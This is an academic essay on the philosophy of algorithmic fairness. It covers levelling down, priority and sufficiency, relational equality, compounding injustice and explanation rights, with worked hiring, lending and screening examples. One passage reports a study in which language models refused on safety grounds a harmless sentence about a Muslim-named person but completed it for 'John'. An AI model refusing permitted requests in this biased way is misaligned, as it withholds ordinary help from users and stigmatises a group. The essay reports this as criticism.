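The philosophy behind the measures is also unsettled. Heidari and colleagues describe a libertarian kind of equal opportunity that lets a firm use any information, including race, as long as it violates nobody's rights. Arif Khan and colleagues reply that this is not equality of opportunity, because it makes nothing equal. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes liberalism as allowing different treatment based on effort or preferences but not on protected characteristics that people did not choose. A luck egalitarian could agree with most of that. The same work places individual fairness closest to the liberal view, but finds it inadequate because its definition does not mention protected characteristics or proxies for them.

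### Loose links or none

These cases are compatible with Castro and colleagues' pluralism about measures, since a measure can serve a principle without matching it in every case. For example, obeying a speed limit is neither necessary nor sufficient for driving safely, but the limit still expresses a concern for safety.

A measure may also describe a fair result without being a good way to reach it. *Philosophy*, a chapter of Hilde Weerts's online textbook, gives the example of a disease that is equally common in two groups but harder to detect in one. Suppose 50 of 100 people are ill in each group, and doctors find all 50 in the first but only 30 in the second. Perfect diagnosis would satisfy demographic parity. But if a hospital enforced parity by treating 20 people picked at random from the 70 undiagnosed in the second group, about 14 of them would be healthy and would undergo an invasive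 treatment they did not need.

The cases are also consistent with a less favourable view, that the measures never expressed egalitarian principles. Castro, in *Just Machines*, argues that calibration, equal false positive rates and counterfactual fairness capture only "formal fairness", the equal and impartial application of rules. If policing is biased, for example, a rule that rates everyone the police would rearrest as high risk is unfair even if a court applies it impartially. Applying a rule impartially is not a distinctively egalitarian aim, since the rule itself may favour the rich. This argument does not extend to demographic parity, which does not depend on the true outcome and so cannot show whether a system applies such a rule correctly.

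The derivations cannot settle which reading is right, because a derivation can be valid even when it rests on an implausible assumption about who has a claim. In the framework of Baumann and colleagues, equal false positive rates follow if only people who lack the predicted property have a claim. That makes sense for bail, where people who will not reoffend have a claim to release. For the aptitude test, it would mean that only unqualified applicants have a claim to the job, yet the derivation is equally valid. A derivation shows what someone would have to believe to defend the measure on egalitarian grounds, but not that anyone believes it. This supports Binns's proposal as advice, since people can use the derivations to identify which assumptions to check before they choose a measure.

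The proposal has less support as a description of what researchers mean by "fairness". According to Weerts's chapter, a notion of equality of opportunity inspired the measure of that name, but the measure misses the more nuanced philosophical versions. Scholars also disagree about which principle each measure corresponds to. Heidari and colleagues derive equalised odds from Rawls, whereas Castro, O'Brien and Schwan associate it with formal equality of opportunity. Some scholars consider demographic parity Rawlsian, while others consider it a misguided attempt at liberalism. If researchers had designed the measures to express particular egalitarian principles, scholars would probably find it easier to agree on which ones.

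## Equal rates, the worst off and having enough

Nearly all the usual fairness measures require some rate to be equal across groups, but they don't specify how high it should be. An employer can equalise two rates by raising the lower one or reducing the higher one. Philosophers use *levelling down* to mean removing an inequality by making the better off worse off without benefiting anyone.

### Two ways to close a gap

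On the aptitude test with 450 applicants, 95% of the qualified minority applicants pass, compared with 82% of the qualified majority applicants. If the employer rejects 25 more qualified minority applicants, 155 of the 190 are accepted, which is also 82%. This closes the gap, but 25 qualified people lose a job and nobody gains one. The employer could instead close the gap without taking a place from anyone by accepting seven more qualified majority applicants, so that 52 of the 55, or 95%, are accepted.

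Accepting seven more people looks obviously better, but the employer doesn't know who is qualified. It has only the test results, so it has to pick at random among people with the same result.

| | Lower the minority's rate | Raise the majority's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whose result changes | 28 rejected | 70 accepted |
| Qualified people among them | 25 | 7 |
| Unqualified people among them | 3 | 63 |
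| Total errors (45 before) | 67 | 101 |
| Total selected (250 before) | 222 | 320 |

An employer who wants equal true positive rates with as few errors as possible will therefore level down, which in this case harms the disadvantaged minority. A second interview for the 100 majority applicants who failed might find the seven without the other 63, but it would cost money.

### Strict egalitarianism by default

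In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue that this is a general problem. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness measure. They lose the least accuracy by changing the predictions about which the model is least confident, since many of those are wrong anyway. Changing uncertain predictions in both groups, to raise one group's rate and lower the other's, therefore loses less accuracy than raising the lower rate to match the higher one.

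They tested this with Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, by running its introductory example on a standard dataset about adults' incomes. They enforced demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn, and each time the software closed the gap partly by worsening the better-performing group's rate. IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, did the same in the code sample they report. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods improved equal opportunity by lowering the average true positive rate of *every* group.

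The toolkit tests alone do not show levelling down in the strict sense, because the worse-off group gained, and the other group's loss may have been necessary for that gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues checked this by raising women's rate of favourable predictions to the level it had reached under demographic parity while leaving men's rate unchanged. The resulting model was more accurate than the one that satisfied demographic parity, so the men's loss had narrowed the gap without otherwise helping the women.

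Developers can easily miss such losses because they tend to report only the difference between groups. A gap that shrinks from 13 points to zero looks the same whether one group's results improved or the other's got worse.

Mittelstadt and colleagues call the pattern "strict egalitarianism by default". A strict egalitarian values only equality, and they think researchers in the field have come to act as if they held this view because it is mathematically convenient. The label is slightly misleading, since developers also value accuracy, and pursuing accuracy is what makes levelling down attractive. But accuracy is not the same as anyone's welfare, so the criticism is still mostly right.

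Their alternative is a *minimum rate constraint*, which requires each group's rate to reach a chosen level. Lowering a group's rate never helps to satisfy it. In their tests, the disadvantaged group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. Reaching full parity this way usually reduces accuracy more than ordinary parity does. In cancer screening, for example, it produces more false alarms, which a hospital needs staff and scanners to follow up. Mittelstadt and colleagues leave the choice of minimum to local discussion.

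Levelling down can also be lawful. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to bring the audience for each housing advertisement closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Suppose the eligible audience is half women and half men, and Meta shows an advertisement 600 times to women and 400 times to men. The settlement allows Meta to correct the imbalance by cutting the women's figure to 400, as Imana, Shen and colleagues point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They ran pairs of identical advertisements with and without Meta's correction, and found that the correction reduced the imbalance but that the same budget reached fewer people. Another method, which splits the advertiser's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

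### When a measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) apply this to fairness. Even if a fair distribution satisfies a certain measure, a developer who optimises for that measure may not produce a fair distribution.

For them, optimising is justified only if it corrects the problem that made the measure appropriate. Suppose biased managers have lowered the appraisal scores of everyone in one group by about the same amount. Lowering that group's cutoff by that amount undoes the bias. Here the developer knows what went wrong and how large the correction should be.

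In another of their cases, poor access to good food has given one group a higher risk of a deadly disease. Although the cause is unjust, demographic parity is the wrong response, because equal rates of diagnosis would mean treating fewer people in the group with more disease. Demographic parity is a suitable response to an unjust gap only when everyone who receives the favourable prediction benefits from it, as they might from being offered a job interview.

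Equalised odds raises a further difficulty when a model predicts less well for one group. Changing cutoffs cannot make its scores more informative, so the method that Hardt and colleagues proposed can equalise the error rates only by adding random errors to the better-predicted group. Weerts and colleagues think this may be defensible when places are scarce. If the employer in the aptitude-test example must fill exactly 250 places, equalising true positive rates means moving about 20 of them from the minority to the majority. About 18 qualified minority applicants lose out, but other people get the jobs, so this is redistribution rather than levelling down. In medical diagnosis, by contrast, missing a disease in one patient does not help another.

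### Parfit's objection

Parfit's objection concerns whether equality is worth having for its own sake, rather than how developers pursue it. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, even when doing so harms some people and helps nobody. For example, abolishing public housing would end any inequality in access to it. Parfit's critics and supporters agree that this would be a terrible policy, but disagree about whether there would be anything good about it.

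Most egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several. A pluralist can say that rejecting the 25 qualified minority applicants is better in one respect, because the gap disappears, and worse overall, because 25 people miss out on a job for no one's benefit. Broome says something similar about giving a kidney to neither of two patients.

This answers the charge that egalitarians must favour levelling down, but not the complaint that levelling down isn't good in any respect. That complaint assumes that nothing can make a situation better unless it is better for someone, which an egalitarian may reject. For example, many people think it is good in one way if a swindler does not get to enjoy the proceeds, even when nobody can recover the money.

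Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen revise the principle of equality so that it favours situations in which everyone is better off over those in which everyone is worse off. They imagine a lifeboat that will sink with all three passengers unless one goes overboard. Strict equality seems to favour letting all three drown, so they conclude that it misdescribes what egalitarians care about.

Levelling down may also have good effects. When opponents sued to stop same-sex couples from marrying in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until a court could settle the matter. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that this was a reasonable way to press for equal treatment. They add that a developer could hold back a model's performance for one group to force a company to improve it for another. But that developer would have a plan for what comes next, whereas an optimiser only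 enforces a fairness measure.

### Four settings for a screening programme

Someone who gives up on equal rates can still care about disadvantaged groups. Suppose a clinic with a limited number of scans uses a model to decide whom to scan for a disease. Groups A and B each contain 100 people with the disease, and the clinic can choose among four settings for the model.

| Setting | Ill people found in A | Ill people found in B | Total |
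|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 50 | 145 |
| 2 | 86 | 58 | 144 |
| 3 | 70 | 62 | 132 |
| 4 | 58 | 58 | 116 |

Write a and b for the rates at which the clinic finds ill people in the two groups. Four principles then give different advice.

| Principle | What the clinic should do | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Minimise the difference between a and b | 4 |
| Maximin | Maximise the smaller of a and b | 3 |
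| Priority to the worse off | Maximise v(a) + v(b), where v rises more and more slowly | 2 |
| Sufficiency, with a minimum of 55% | Make both a and b at least 55% | 2, 3 or 4 |

For priority, the table uses the square root for v, so each extra patient found counts for more in a group where the clinic finds few. Setting 2 scores 16.89 and setting 1 scores 16.82. A function that favoured the worse off heavily enough would rank setting 3 first, as maximin does. Minimum rate constraints are a form of sufficiency, and they usually use accuracy to break ties. If the clinic breaks the tie by the number of patients found, it chooses setting 2.

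Moving from setting 2 to setting 4 is pure levelling down, since A loses 28 patients and B gains none. Only priority always counts against such a move. Maximin gives no reason for or against it, because the lower rate is 58% in both settings. Sufficiency gives no reason either way here. A pluralist egalitarian who cares about the total as well as the gap would choose setting 4 only if closing the gap by one point mattered more than finding two patients.

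Equality-based measures are still the most common kind, according to Wilms and Heitz in *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), but developers can now build any of these principles into a system. Wilms and Heitz prove that separate cutoffs for each group give the best trade-offs with the decision-maker's goals under all of these principles. Some of the resulting rules accept the people in a group who are less likely to succeed and reject those who are more likely to, which the people rejected could reasonably call unfair. An average also hides differences within a group, so the worst-off group may not contain the worst-off person. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), reports cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness left certain subgroups significantly worse off.

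Applying maximin to one model at a time can also harm the people it should protect, because the group that does worst under one model may be well off in general. On the aptitude test, the majority has the lower true positive rate. With 250 places to fill, raising the lower rate as far as possible means moving the same 20 places to the majority from the minority, whom other employers already turn down. Rawls avoids this problem because he did not intend his principle for single decisions. A developer could try to follow him by asking who is worst off overall, but would need to know a lot about people's lives outside the model.

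### Profit and welfare

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) objects to most fairness measures for a different reason. He argues that they reflect the interests of the decision-maker and not those of disadvantaged groups. Suppose an employer hires everyone whose expected contribution to profits exceeds the wage. If the people hired from one group are more productive than those hired from another, the employer might make more money by hiring more of the first group and fewer of the second. Economists have tested for discrimination by comparing the productivity of the people hired from each group. This test is essentially predictive parity, and under it an employer discriminates by failing to maximise profits.

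Kasy also proves that as an employer gets closer to hiring exactly the people who are worth the wage, differences between groups in error rates and predictive values shrink towards zero. This doesn't hold for demographic parity, which even a perfect predictor can violate.

One of his examples is a company that promotes whoever will contribute most to profits. Its algorithm passes over two black employees because it predicts that they will have children or elderly relatives to look after. An economist finds no bias, since the algorithm maximises profits as intended. Kasy would instead judge promotions by their effect on people's welfare, and would maximise the average of v(Y), where Y is a person's welfare and v rises more and more slowly as Y increases. This is the priority formula again, applied to individuals. Even demographic parity falls short by this standard, because if one group starts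 out worse off and both groups are promoted at the same rate, the first group stays behind.

The proof shows less than Kasy suggests. With perfect prediction, every qualified applicant gets the job, so one could equally say that the measures express the interests of qualified applicants. With an imperfect test, satisfying the measures can conflict with maximising profits. For example, equalising true positive rates on the aptitude test causes the employer to make at least 22 extra errors. Kasy is more persuasive about what counts as merit. Equalised odds and predictive parity take the employer's idea of a good worker as given, so neither can be used to detect that this idea penalises people who care for relatives.

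Looking at welfare also means looking at what happens after a decision. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) notes that equal selection rates or equal opportunity can widen differences between groups over time. It proposes limiting the gap between the groups' average scores after the decisions have taken effect. Limiting the gap does not by itself rule out lowering the higher average, however.

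Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compare equality with maximin in a model of lending where repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. A lender gives some weight to fairness and the rest to its own losses. As the weight on fairness increases, maximin never lowers any group's acceptance rate, while equality may lower the advantaged group's. (The clinic's maximin setting does cost group A, because scans are scarce and loans in this model are not.)

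With credit data on black and white Americans, they found that a lender that gave fairness little weight would often have done better by giving it more. Borrowers who had narrowly missed the old cutoff repaid often enough to become better customers, so the fairer policy left the lender no worse off in the end. But if the lender counts its losses as prediction errors, it can also gain when borrowers default, because defaulting lowers their scores and makes them easier to classify. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore warn against treating a lender's gain as evidence that borrowers are better off.

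### Are priority and sufficiency egalitarian?

The content of Binns's placeholder view depends on which principles count as egalitarian. Wilms and Heitz treat maximin, priority and sufficiency as alternatives to egalitarianism, but Mittelstadt and colleagues note that some egalitarians regard maximin as enough.

Suppose the clinic had only ever served group B and found 58% of its ill patients. There would be no inequality between groups to object to, but someone who gives priority to the worse off would still have as much reason to find the next ill patient. A minimum rate would also still apply.

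The priority view as programmers implement it may be closer to egalitarianism than Parfit's version is. Wilms and Heitz describe it as giving extra weight to the disadvantaged group. If that means whichever group is doing worse, group B, at 58%, gets the extra weight when group A is at 86% but loses it if A falls to 50%. For Parfit, how much a benefit to B matters would not depend on how A is doing.

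If "egalitarian" covers only views that object to inequality in itself, the placeholder view leaves out Kasy's proposal and minimum rate constraints, although both are attempts to make algorithms fairer. If the term covers every view that counts people as equals, it includes these proposals but also utilitarianism, which gives everyone's welfare the same weight, and the placeholder view then has very little content. Binns would do better to include any view on which people who have less deserve special concern. Maximin and priority fit that description, but sufficiency fits it only up to a point, because it allows a gap of any size once the clinic finds 55% of the ill people in each group.

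## Equal standing and past injustice

Equality, priority and sufficiency, as principles for distribution, all concern how much each group gets. In a 1999 essay, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians should instead aim to end oppression and create a community whose members stand as equals. If she is right, a search engine or a chatbot can violate equality without changing how much anyone gets.

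### Anderson's society of equals

Anderson was attacking luck egalitarianism, the view that only unchosen disadvantages are unfair. She objected that a state following this view would not treat people with equal respect. It would abandon people who bring disaster on themselves, such as an uninsured driver who causes a crash and needs a hospital. It would also insult the people it helps, because to compensate them for lacking talent or good looks, it must first judge them inferior. If a benefits agency used a model to score how untalented each claimant was and paid them accordingly, claimants would have reason to feel degraded even if the payments were accurate and generous.

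Arneson (2000), in *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism*, favours giving priority to the worse off, so the driver's need can outweigh his fault. This is a better reply to the charge of abandonment than to the charge of insult, because the agency would still have to score people.

Anderson later described three kinds of social hierarchy, and Kong (2025) applies them to algorithms in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* In a hierarchy of esteem, public stereotypes mark a group out for contempt. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions give some groups' interests more weight than others'. In a hierarchy of domination, some people hold arbitrary and unaccountable power over others. In all three, laws, norms and habits maintain lasting inequalities between groups. A single rude remark therefore doesn't create a hierarchy, though software that repeats it to millions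 of people might help sustain one.

### Harm without a lost benefit

Turkish uses the same pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she". When people used software to translate "She is a doctor" into Turkish and back into English, the result was often "He is a doctor", while "He is a nurse" became "She is a nurse". Researchers call this a *representational harm*, in which a system reinforces a group's lower status. They distinguish this from an *allocative harm*, in which a system withholds opportunities or resources, such as a job or a loan.

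Kong discusses four overlapping kinds of representational harm. The translations stereotype women. Photo software that labelled black people as gorillas demeaned them. A search engine that answers "lesbian wedding" mostly with heterosexual weddings erases lesbians. Airport body scanners that make staff choose "male" or "female" for each passenger reify sex, which means they treat a social category as natural and fixed. These scanners also often set off alarms for nonbinary travellers.

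Kong argues, following the philosopher Erin Beeghly, that a stereotype can do harm even when it is accurate. On this view, even if most doctors are men, the translations could still teach girls that authority belongs to men. Kong's argument depends on how much translation software has this effect, which Kong doesn't measure.

Kong's research team asked language models from major South Korean technology companies for stories involving an unsolved murder, a culprit, a Pakistani and a Canadian, and the models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit. This work was exploratory and Kong does not say how many stories the models wrote, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Kong also cites Chehbouni and colleagues, who found that models refused on safety grounds to complete a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, but completed the same sentence about John by having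 him fly to Hawaii. A safeguard meant to prevent offensive text had associated a Muslim name with violence.

### Can a distribution capture disrespect?

Kong proposes a framework in which distributive equality explains why allocative harms are wrong, relational equality explains why representational harms are wrong, and neither principle reduces to the other.

She takes this structure from the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who distinguishes unjust distribution from *misrecognition*, in which cultural patterns mark some people as less worthy than others. Fraser holds that most real injustices involve both. Axel Honneth, who debated her in a joint book in 2003, agreed that respect does not reduce to distribution. But he thought that unjust distribution was itself a form of misrecognition, because what a job pays depends on how far society values the people who do it. On his account, care work pays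 badly because people see it as something women do naturally and not as an achievement. Fraser replied with the example of a skilled white worker who loses his job when a speculative merger closes his factory. He suffers an economic injustice, but nobody has held him in contempt.

The dispute bears on a lawsuit against YouTube by gay and transgender video makers, who alleged that its software wrongly flagged videos containing words like "gay" as adult content, costing them advertising income. Kong sees two wrongs, the lost income and the message that gay life is indecent. Honneth could treat the lost income as one effect of the disrespect. Kong prefers two principles partly because people who rely on one tend to neglect whatever it treats as secondary. That is a good practical reason to keep both, but one might still explain the other.

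The framework may reach verdicts that a distributive account cannot, depending on how broad the distributive account is. For some of Kong's examples, comparing rates is enough. If the Pakistani character is the culprit in every story, a developer can aim to make that true of only half the stories. A test that swapped names would reveal that the model refuses to write about Mohammed but not about John. Kong also counts facial recognition that often fails on black women's faces as erasure, but unequal error rates already show that something is wrong.

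Other harms can remain when the rates are equal. After critics complained about a lack of diversity, Google's Gemini produced more varied images of people, including an Asian Nazi soldier. The greater variety is an improvement by the standard of demographic parity, but Kong calls the result disrespectful. Or suppose a system is asked for 100 pictures of scientists and draws 50 women and 50 men, but describes the men's discoveries and the women's looks. A developer could count such descriptions too, but would first need to know that they are demeaning, which rates don't show.

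A distributive egalitarian can still reply that respect is one of the goods to distribute. Rawls, for example, included the social bases of self-respect among the goods that a just society distributes. Kong answers, with Anderson, that esteem is a relation between people, whereas money is something each person holds separately. She adds that we should want equal respect because people are moral equals, which is the relational principle. Her argument is persuasive about why equal respect matters, but a follower of Rawls could still condemn all the same systems. Kong's framework reaches different verdicts from the usual fairness measures, but not clearly from every distributive theory. Binns can easily accommodate her framework, since relational equality is an egalitarian concern and he had already mentioned unfair representation.

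### When the data are accurate

Past injustice can make data inaccurate, as biased policing does to arrest records. It can also change the facts that accurate data record. For example, people whom employers have discriminated against have lower incomes. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, warns that better data will not remedy this second problem.

Suppose a lender predicts repayment from whether applicants have savings. It earns 10 on each repaid loan and loses 60 on each default, so a loan is profitable only if the chance of repayment is above 86%.

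| Applicants | Number | Would repay | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, with savings | 300 | 285 (95%) | Lend |
| White, without savings | 200 | 170 (85%) | Refuse |
| Black, with savings | 100 | 95 (95%) | Lend |
| Black, without savings | 400 | 340 (85%) | Refuse |

Savings predict repayment equally well for black and white applicants, so the model is calibrated within groups. But it accepts only 22% of the black applicants who would repay, compared with 63% of the white ones.

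Hellman argues that we have a moral reason not to *compound* an injustice someone has suffered. An actor compounds an injustice by taking it, or its direct effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the harm worse. In one of her examples, a life insurer charges Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse, and abuse victims are more likely to die during the term of the policy. The insurer did not abuse Amy, but it adds a financial harm to the physical one by using the abuse to set her price.

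Hellman also describes Darnell, who has missed out on jobs because of his race and black-sounding name, so he earns less than he otherwise would. If he has saved little as a result, the lender in the table compounds the injustice by refusing him. Using another predictor might not help. Hellman imagines a lender that replaces income with credit history, health and marital status, and points out that discrimination may have damaged all three.

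The lender does not know each applicant's history, but Hellman thinks good evidence of injustice is enough to give the lender a reason, and that the reason is stronger the more likely the injustice is. Other considerations can outweigh that reason. She accepts that it may make a difference only to people who narrowly miss the standard, but they include the applicants without savings, who have an 85% chance of repaying when the lender needs 86%.

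### The person and the pattern

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), Eidelson focuses on how a decision will affect society rather than on what has happened to the applicant. An inequality is *patterned* when it follows a socially salient line such as race or sex. He argues that a patterned inequality does damage that an equally large unpatterned one would not.

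If race predicts skills, employers will use it as a shortcut. Black people who expect this have less reason to acquire the skills, which makes the shortcut more accurate. Segregation makes this worse because people rely on neighbours and relatives for money and contacts. Stigma leads others to see the resulting poverty as normal or deserved. Much of this resembles what Moreau calls subordination, but Eidelson prefers "pattern" because the word does not imply that anyone did wrong. His reason to change the pattern would be just as strong if it had arisen innocently.

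Selecting people by predicted performance can make a pattern of inequality worse than it would be if they were selected by actual performance. In one lending example, Black applicants make up 49% of those who would repay but only 25% of those who get loans. Eidelson explains that high performers from a disadvantaged group tend to look less promising in advance because they have less in common with other high performers.

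Hellman and Eidelson would both object to the refusal of Darnell, but they disagree about other applicants.

| Applicant without savings | Would refusal compound an injustice? | Would refusal sustain the racial pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Black man whose employers paid him less because of his race | Yes | Yes |
| Black woman who recently immigrated and has suffered little racial injustice | No | Yes |
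| White man whose employer stole his wages | Yes | No |
| White man who lost his savings in a flood | No | No |

Hellman leaves open whether there is also a reason not to compound misfortune. Such a reason would cover the flood victim and bring Hellman close to the luck egalitarians. Eidelson gives the example of a minimum height for prison guards, which excludes more women than men. Women's shorter height is not the result of a wrong done to them, so the rule compounds no injustice, but it helps keep women out of a male profession.

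Eidelson's argument depends on effects, so it can support the stricter lender. He imagines a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria and lends to many black applicants who then lose their homes. If the lender in the table accepted the 400 black applicants without savings, 340 would repay and 60 would default. If a default hurts a borrower more than about six times as much as a repaid loan helps one, these loans would do more harm than good on average. Hellman's objection to refusing the loans would also be weaker, since refusing Darnell a loan that is likely to leave him worse off does not add to the harm he has suffered.

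A better response may be to learn more about the people who look risky. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) shows that a credit model using only financial features can still favour people from groups with higher averages, and that gathering more information can help creditworthy people from other groups. Suppose rent records divide the applicants without savings, black and white, into two halves, one with a 95% repayment rate and the other with 75%. The lender can then profitably accept the first half, and would reach 66% of the black applicants who would repay and 84% of the white ones. The gap would fall from 41 percentage points to 18. Hellman would caution that discrimination also affects people's ability to pay their rent on time.

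### Does the lender use the injustice?

Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is a wrong in its own right. He thinks other concerns explain why Hellman's examples are troubling. Amy is already badly off through no fault of her own, and we have reason not to make such people worse off, whether they suffered an injustice or an illness. The insurer also seems to treat domestic abuse as just another factor in its calculations, which suggests it finds the abuse tolerable.

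Neither concern depends on the history that Hellman's account requires. Suppose an employer rejects a wealthy black immigrant because of a generalisation about black candidates that is true only because of racism in the country she has moved to. The employer is exploiting an injustice, and this seems objectionable even if the immigrant never suffered from it.

Conversely, the sense of exploitation disappears if the decision-maker's criterion would be just as useful in a world without the injustice. Eidelson imagines a prison that uses a personality test for violent tendencies to decide on early release. One prisoner fails because childhood abuse made him violent. The prison has no interest in the abuse, and Eidelson thinks it owes this prisoner the same as anyone else who is equally dangerous, equally badly off and equally responsible for his situation.

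Savings are probably like the personality test. They would help people repay loans after losing a job even if nobody had ever suffered discrimination, so on Eidelson's view the lender is not exploiting racism. Hellman could reply that the lender chooses its own criteria and knows why many black applicants fail them. Eidelson reports that she stands by her view and suggests that their intuitions may simply differ. His argument does show that her cases are weaker evidence than they first appear, because each involves several wrongs at once.

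Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, turn a similar distinction into a test of whether a piece of evidence would still predict the outcome in a similar world without the relevant injustice. If it wouldn't, people should be more cautious about using it to impose burdens. A postcode fails the test as a predictor of creditworthiness, because it predicts repayment largely through segregation and unequal access to wealth.

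Loi and colleagues compare two police systems that send patrols to the same minority neighbourhoods. One predicts crime from historical records, while the other responds to crimes that evenly spaced cameras have just recorded. Both expose residents to more mistaken stops, so Loi and colleagues argue that both compound injustice by Hellman's standard. Yet the first seems less fair. They argue that this is because cameras would still show where crimes happen in a just society, whereas old crime records would mostly lose their predictive power.

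Evidence that fails the test can still be useful for deciding whom to help. If unstable housing predicts that a drug will fail because patients miss appointments, Loi and colleagues would have the hospital offer transport and support instead of refusing treatment. A lender could likewise use postcodes to decide where to offer financial advice.

People applying the test have to imagine a just society, and they may imagine it differently. Savings pass the test if people in that society still have to rely on their own money when they lose a job. If that society has generous unemployment insurance, savings might predict repayment much less well. Loi and colleagues accept that such judgements are uncertain and ask only for reasonable confidence.

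### Worse predictions for the worse off

Background injustice may also matter to how well a model ought to perform. Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without disproportionately worsening it for advantaged ones. The lender's model fails this test if rent records are available, because using them would help it identify more of the reliable borrowers of both races.

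The principle does not require equal rates, so it gives no reason to make a model worse for white applicants when black applicants gain nothing. But it does not specify how large a decline would be disproportionate.

According to Lazar and Stone, a model's poor performance is worse when it has an objectionable cause. They give the example of exam-monitoring software that works badly for students with darker skin, partly because camera makers have treated lighter skin as normal. Poor performance is also worse, in their view, when a powerful organisation endorses the model. They think Hedden's coin-reading predictor seems fair because his example has no stakes and no unjust history, and the difference between the rooms is a statistical accident. If the game were repeated with real benefits and burdens, they think it would start to seem less fair, and even less fair if one room's occupants were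 already oppressed.

Lazar and Stone keep the justice of predictions separate from the justice of decisions, because otherwise engineers might adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society and bypass the democratic process. Loi and colleagues object that the principle cannot explain the difference between the two police systems, since both operate in the same unjust society.

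### What can one lender owe?

Some scholars think improving the model is the wrong place to start. Green (2021), in *Impossibility of What?*, argues that the dominant "formal" approach to fairness analyses decisions too narrowly to help much in pursuing equality. His "substantive" approach starts from social hierarchies and asks what would weaken them, which may mean changing what decision-makers do with a prediction. If courts responded to a high risk score by helping defendants get to their hearings instead of jailing them, unequal error rates would do defendants much less harm, even though the theorems about incompatible measures would still be true.

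Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang go further with their 2021 proposal for "algorithmic reparation". They want people to build and judge systems by whether those systems help undo the harms of oppression, and to abandon some systems. Kong quotes their view that "the problems of algorithmic systems are the problems of social systems". Zhang (2022) argues on relational grounds for an "affirmative" version of the risk-assessment tools used in criminal justice. Most discussion of racial fairness in that area has focused on equal accuracy.

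The case of Uber shows why a fair formula may not be enough. A study of more than a million drivers found that women earned less than men and attributed the gap to experience, speed and location, not to discrimination by the algorithm or by customers. Kong recounts the response of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, who argue that harassment drives women off the platform before they gain experience, that people judge women more harshly for driving fast, and that women avoid some profitable areas because they are unsafe. Uber could reduce the harassment but could not make a city safe for women by itself.

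The main objection to asking individual companies for reparation is that a company such as a lender did not create the racial wealth gap and cannot close it. It may also be a poor judge of who deserves reparation, and it has no democratic authority to decide. Eidelson adds that people who narrowly miss a loan or a job are seldom the poorest, so a company might do more for the worst off by keeping its selection criteria and giving the poorest people the money that changing the criteria would have cost.

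The objection has less force against Hellman, who distinguishes a duty to compensate victims from a limit on how others may treat them. Someone who owes Darnell no compensation may still have a reason not to add to his losses. Acting on that reason is not always ruinous. If the lender in the table dropped its savings rule for everyone, it would still make a profit of 2,300, down from 2,600.

Competition may still make dropping the rule too much to ask of one company. A rival that kept the rule could offer cheaper loans to people with savings and attract the best customers. Hellman sees the same difficulty for an insurer that stops charging abuse victims more, and suggests that a law binding all insurers may be necessary. She cites a count of 42 American states that already prohibit at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

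## Complaints that compare no one, and whether an algorithm can be fair

A law against charging abuse victims more would protect Amy from a high price set for one bad reason, but it would not help a customer whom the insurer overcharges by mistake or one who cannot find out how the insurer set her price. These customers can complain without comparing themselves with anyone, so their complaints are non-comparative in Feinberg's sense. If they are complaints of unfairness, an account of fairness based on equality leaves them out.

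### Equally bad for everyone

Suppose the employer with 450 applicants drops the aptitude test and draws 250 names at random. On average, the draw selects 56% of the qualified and 56% of the unqualified applicants in each group, so it satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds, which the test violated. But it selects only about 136 qualified people, compared with 225 under the test. A qualified applicant who is rejected can complain that the employer should have used a method that took her ability into account, and her complaint does not depend on how the other applicants fared.

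The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this complaint, about a system that works badly in general, from the complaint of someone whom a good system misjudges. Even the aptitude test rejected 20 qualified people. Every practical way of hiring makes some mistakes, so it is hard to see how a mistake could be unfair just for being a mistake. The complaint about a generally bad system is stronger, but it requires a standard for how good a system ought to be. If the employer's interviewers used to find 140 qualified people and a crude new tool finds 150, the tool is an improvement even though it is still poor. Whether applicants can object to it depends on what the employer owes them.

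### A right to know why

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for rating schoolteachers, to help officials decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and its developer kept the details private, so dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify using a measure they could not explain. Her question would have been just as valid if the model had rated every group of teachers equally well.

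Vredenburgh uses this case in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt their behaviour to the rules. A teacher does this when she comments on a proposed rating system, plans her lessons to meet its standards or contests a rating she thinks is wrong. She can't do any of this well if the system is opaque.

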